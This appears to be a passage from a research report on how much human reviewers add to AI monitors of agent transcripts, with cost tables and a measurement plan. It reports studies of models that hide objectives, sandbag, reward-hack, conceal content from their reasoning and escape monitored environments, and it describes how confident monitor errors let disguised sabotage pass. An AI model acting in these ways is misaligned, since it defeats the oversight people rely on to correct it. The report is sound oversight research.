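A case-by-case comparison undervalues this kind of discovery, as it does the harmful images that Facebook's reviewers identify. Suppose 8 of the 20 harmful transcripts the monitor misses in the invented queue use the same unfamiliar trick. A reviewer finds one and describes the trick, the operator adds the description to the monitor's instructions, and the monitor catches the other seven. The case-by-case comparison would credit the reviewer with only one of the eight catches. To measure the full contribution, the analyst can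 run the monitor with the old and new instructions on the same transcripts and count the extra catches and false alarms.

In 2025, Anthropic tested discovery more directly by asking people to investigate a model instead of a set of transcripts. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the AI systems that stand in for human judgement during training. Four teams who had not been told the model's objective then tried to identify it, and the researchers who had trained the model graded their reports. Three teams succeeded. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data, so success may have depended more on the available evidence than on the investigators' skill.

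Anthropic later gave the same problem to an automated investigator. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. People did better, but four teams are a very small sample, and each team pooled the work of several researchers. The automated investigator used models from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

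Human investigators did much worse in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, where a team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. In the second phase, it caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly accused two of the three honest ones. The team sometimes gave a model extra training to see whether hidden ability appeared, but this sometimes improved honest models too. The result gives no reason to assume that careful human investigation is reliable, though five models are too few to show that the team was worse than chance. AI control evaluations, which test safety measures against a model that may be trying to defeat them, allow a fixed number of human audits, so their results depend on how reliable the researchers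 assume an audit to be.

### When the model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Both people and monitors get a lot of information from the reasoning a model writes as it works. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this reasoning outperform those that see only the model's actions. In METR's test, hiding the reasoning made monitors worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the agent's code. In the Hugging Face investigation, the reasoning helped investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, which would have been hard to establish from their actions alone.

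This source of evidence is becoming less dependable. Taylor and colleagues report, based on tests of frontier models before release, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures from this work at AISI in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

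AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. In the simulated environment with the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, though this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

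Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In their experiments at OpenAI, models that were better at predicting text could also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some later stages of training could give models more control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues treat these two abilities as evidence for their prediction, but call them imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

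A human reviewer can't make up for this by reading the same transcript more carefully. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful transcripts in the invented queue are recognisable only from the agent's reasoning, and that this reasoning disappears. If the monitor and the reviewer do as well as before on the other 80, and their errors there are independent, the results change as follows:

| | Readable reasoning | No readable reasoning |
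|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 80 | 64 |
| Caught only by the reviewer | 10 | 8 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 28 |
| Reviewer's catch rate on the monitor's misses | 50% | 22% |

The reviewer is as skilled as before but now catches a much smaller share of what the monitor misses, because the monitor's new misses are transcripts that the reviewer can't recognise either. To find them, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the transcript, such as server logs, the current state of the database or a conversation with the user.

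## Where does human review add the most for its cost?

People can read only a small share of what AI agents do, so an operator has to choose which transcripts reviewers see. The 50 flagged transcripts that people at Anthropic review each week would take about four hours at five minutes each. Reading all 100,000 flags at that rate would take about 8,300 hours, the work of more than 200 full-time people. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that the company escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' runs for review.

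The marginal yield of review is the number of additional correct decisions per reviewer hour:

marginal yield = (correct decisions with the extra review − correct decisions without it) ÷ extra hours

When harm is rare, catches and false alarms need separate counts. If the reviewer in the invented queue acts as a second net and reads all 9,425 cleared transcripts, the 10 extra catches come with 188 extra false alarms, so the number of correct decisions falls by 178. At five minutes a transcript, with independent errors and the bell-curve scores assumed earlier, the figures are:

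| Transcripts read | Hours | Change in catches | Change in false alarms | Hours per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,425 cleared | 785 | +10 | +188 | 79 |
| The 1,000 highest-scoring cleared | 83 | +6.3 | +20 | 13 |
| The other 8,425 cleared | 702 | +3.7 | +168 | 190 |
| The 575 flagged, with the reviewer deciding | 48 | −40 | −485 | No extra catches |

Review takes an average of 79 hours per catch, but the reviewer finds most of what they can add in the first 83 hours. After that, each catch takes about 190 hours. Reading the flagged transcripts removes about ten false alarms an hour but also loses almost one catch.

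The 1,000 highest-scoring cleared transcripts each have a chance of harm between 0.6% and 2.7%. For an operator that investigates anything above 1%, these are the borderline cases, even though a monitor's usual confidence score would show at least 97% confidence that each is harmless. When harm is rare, hardly any transcript comes near a 50% chance, so the operator should measure uncertainty by distance from its own threshold for investigating.

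These costs are also calculated for a reviewer who catches half of what the monitor misses. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. A reviewer with that catch rate would find one harmful transcript in the 785 hours.

Five minutes may also be too low an estimate. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice assistant. Three raters would need about 35 hours for 100 conversations, while AI judges would cost a few dollars. Many agent transcripts are far longer than a five-minute conversation.

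### Delegation by confidence

One common way to direct reviewers' time is delegation by confidence, in which the monitor decides the clear cases and people decide the uncertain ones. Its effect on accuracy is simple to calculate:

gain over the monitor alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the monitor's accuracy on them)

Suppose a monitor is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and the operator sends human reviewers the 200 cases on which the monitor is least confident. If those 200 include 60 of the monitor's errors and reviewers are right on 80% of them, reviewers make 40 errors instead of 60, and the total falls to 80. If the monitor's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 cases include only 20 of them. Reviewers still make 40 errors, so the total rises to 120. The total also rises to 120 if the confidence is informative but reviewers are right on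 only 60% of their cases. Delegation therefore needs both a monitor whose confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong and reviewers who do better than the monitor on those low-confidence cases.

How well confidence ranks errors varies a great deal between models. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu set aside the half on which each model was least confident, as if people were going to judge it, and measured the error rate on the rest. The last two columns follow from Hu's figures for four of the models:

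| Model | Errors on all items | Errors on the confident half | Share of errors sent to people | Model's accuracy on the uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% | 74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% | 40% |

A random half of the items would contain 50% of the errors, so OLMo's confidence is only a little better than random selection at choosing what people should review. Hu didn't test people on the uncertain half. Reviewers would have to be right more than 77% of the time on that half to improve on Qwen. They could beat Llama there by guessing at random, but a third of Llama's unchecked decisions would still be wrong.

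Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. OLMo's confidence was among the best calibrated of the six, yet delegation reduced its error rate the least. Hu also rescaled each model's confidence to match its accuracy better, which cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Rescaling didn't change the order of the items, so the same ones would have gone to people. These small open models are less capable than the ones companies now use as monitors, so their error rates matter less here than the differences between them.

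A model's confidence may be least useful for choosing which cases people should review when the task is detecting deception. On three deception-detection datasets, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, with an ROC area of about 0.50. On two of the three, people's errors overlapped with the model's less than on most other tasks, so people had something to add, but the model's confidence couldn't identify the cases where they would add it. On the wider mix of safety tasks that Shi and colleagues used, the area was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters predicted whether they were right less well, with an area of 0.64.

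### An experiment where the combination worked

Both conditions held in the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 AI-written sentences. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. People decided the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, and the AI decided the rest.

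| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. That is about 30 more correct decisions. The raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence had on average 5.5 ratings, so rating the uncertain sentences took about 61 hours, or about two hours per extra correct decision. Having people rate every sentence would have taken about 420 hours, and replacing all the AI's verdicts with theirs would have lowered accuracy.

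Raising the confidence threshold sends people more sentences, and above 74%, or roughly 600 sentences, the combination no longer beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high.

Some of the further rise to 91.3% may come from practice. The assisted ratings came from a later round open to previous participants, and in a still later round, unassisted raters brought the combination to 90.3%. But the assistance did help at first, raising individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3% when Jain and colleagues ran assisted and unassisted groups at the same time.

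### Calculating the best division of labour

An operator can vary both which cases people decide and what the AI tells them, which leaves too many designs to test one by one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, calculate the best design from a single curve. Suppose a calibrated AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x will classify the statement correctly. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the rule is:

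let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise, send the case to a person

Economists call V(x) a sufficient statistic because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think or how hard they work. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on which other cases the AI decides by itself. The shape of V(x) determines whether people should see the exact probability or a vaguer signal. In this experiment V(x) was convex, which favours showing the exact probability.

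To estimate the curve, the team recruited 1,501 people online and had each judge 30 statements with GPT-4o's assessment on the screen. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%, people overruled it too often and would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was unsure about.

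Agarwal and colleagues trace most of this under-response to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would add only 0.1. In Agarwal and Moehring's experiment, the problem was the weight radiologists gave the AI, not overconfidence.

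The team then tested the designs on about 2,000 new people. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw:

| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
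| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best design beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and took about 21 minutes of human time per extra correct decision. Showing people the AI's assessment accounted for only 0.2 points of this, which could easily be chance. That makes sense, because the AI's assessment of an uncertain case is close to 50% and so gives people little information. The DeepMind raters received search results and quotations, which can be useful even when the AI's assessment is inconclusive.

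A fitted formula that combined people's answers with the AI's assessments reached 75.3%, hardly better than selective automation. But people had given those answers after seeing the AI's assessment, so the formula included no independent first judgements.

People add less when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to calculate the best design for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of statements. The share of statements sent to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol, and the gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. People would have to check about 20 statements for each extra correct decision with GPT-4o, and about 35 with Sol. The estimate for Sol is uncertain because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the team examined.

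### Errors that the monitor makes with confidence

If people review only the cases the monitor is uncertain about, they miss the ones where it is confident and wrong. DeepMind's fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it decided without human review. In AI oversight, confident errors may be the most serious, since an agent that disguises sabotage well will get a low suspicion score from the monitor. Shi and colleagues warn that delegating cases by confidence may keep such errors from human reviewers.

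Reviewing only flagged and borderline transcripts can't show whether the monitor's confident errors are becoming more common. Suppose agents learn a new trick, and the number of harmful transcripts among the 8,425 lowest-scoring in the queue rises from 7 to 50, while the flagged and borderline transcripts look the same as before. A random sample of 500 from the low-scoring group would contain about three harmful ones, and a reviewer who recognises half of harmful transcripts would have a 77% chance of finding at least one.

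This sample estimates how often the monitor is confidently wrong, so an operator should give it a separate budget that doesn't depend on how many cases it catches. If review work were ranked by marginal yield, this sample would be cut first, because it takes 42 hours and would usually catch nothing before the new trick appears.

Some companies already have people check decisions that an automated judge made confidently. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agent systems in pilot or full use. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had experts review the outputs on which the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people and 52% used AI judges.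 So checking confident decisions is practical, but Pan and colleagues don't report how large the random samples were or how many errors reviewers found in them. For voice assistants, *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* allows for people to check a random 10% of the scores that don't already require human judgement.

At frontier AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues describe people reviewing only subsets of what the monitors flag, often after another AI has looked first.

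### A measurement plan

An organisation could measure what its own reviewers add. For a queue like the invented one, each round might go as follows:

1. Log the monitor's full score for every transcript, along with the monitor's version and instructions. Rerun it on some transcripts to see how much the score varies by chance.
2. Draw a random sample of 100 flagged transcripts, 150 of the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared ones and 350 of the other 8,425. Record each transcript's chance of selection.
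3. Plant about 20 harmful transcripts with known answers among them, including kinds that the monitor tends to miss.
4. Have a reviewer judge each transcript before seeing the monitor's output. The reviewer records a probability of harm, the observations behind it and the time spent, and then sees the output and makes a final decision. If reviewers normally see the output from the start, include a random group that does.
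5. Send every real transcript on which the first judgement and the monitor disagree to independent adjudicators. Include about 40 cases on which they agree, since both may be wrong.
6. Predict harm from the monitor's score alone, then from the score and the reviewer's first judgement together, weighting each real transcript by its chance of selection. Report the reviewer's catch rate on the monitor's misses, and the hours per extra catch in each range of scores.
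7. Repeat the measurement after every change of monitor, and from time to time in between, because reviewers improve with practice.

Reading the 620 transcripts would take about 52 hours. The reviewer and monitor would disagree on about 102 of the real transcripts, mostly ones that the monitor flags and the reviewer clears. At half an hour per case, adjudicators would need another 71 hours for these and the 40 agreed cases. The whole round would take about 123 hours, less than a sixth of the time needed to read every cleared transcript.

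One round gives only a rough answer, because the 600 real transcripts would contain about 16 harmful ones, and the monitor would have missed only about two of those. The operator can pool rounds as long as the monitor stays the same. Ten rounds would include about 200 planted cases, enough for a usable estimate of how often the reviewer catches what the monitor misses. Planting all 200 in one round would be faster but would make harm unrealistically common.

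The operator can run a new monitor on the stored transcripts straight away. The reviewers' first judgements are still usable because they did not depend on the old monitor's score, so the operator can estimate what people would add to the new monitor before anyone reads another transcript. The operator still needs a fresh random sample of the transcripts the new monitor clears, because these may include harmful ones that the old monitor would have flagged.
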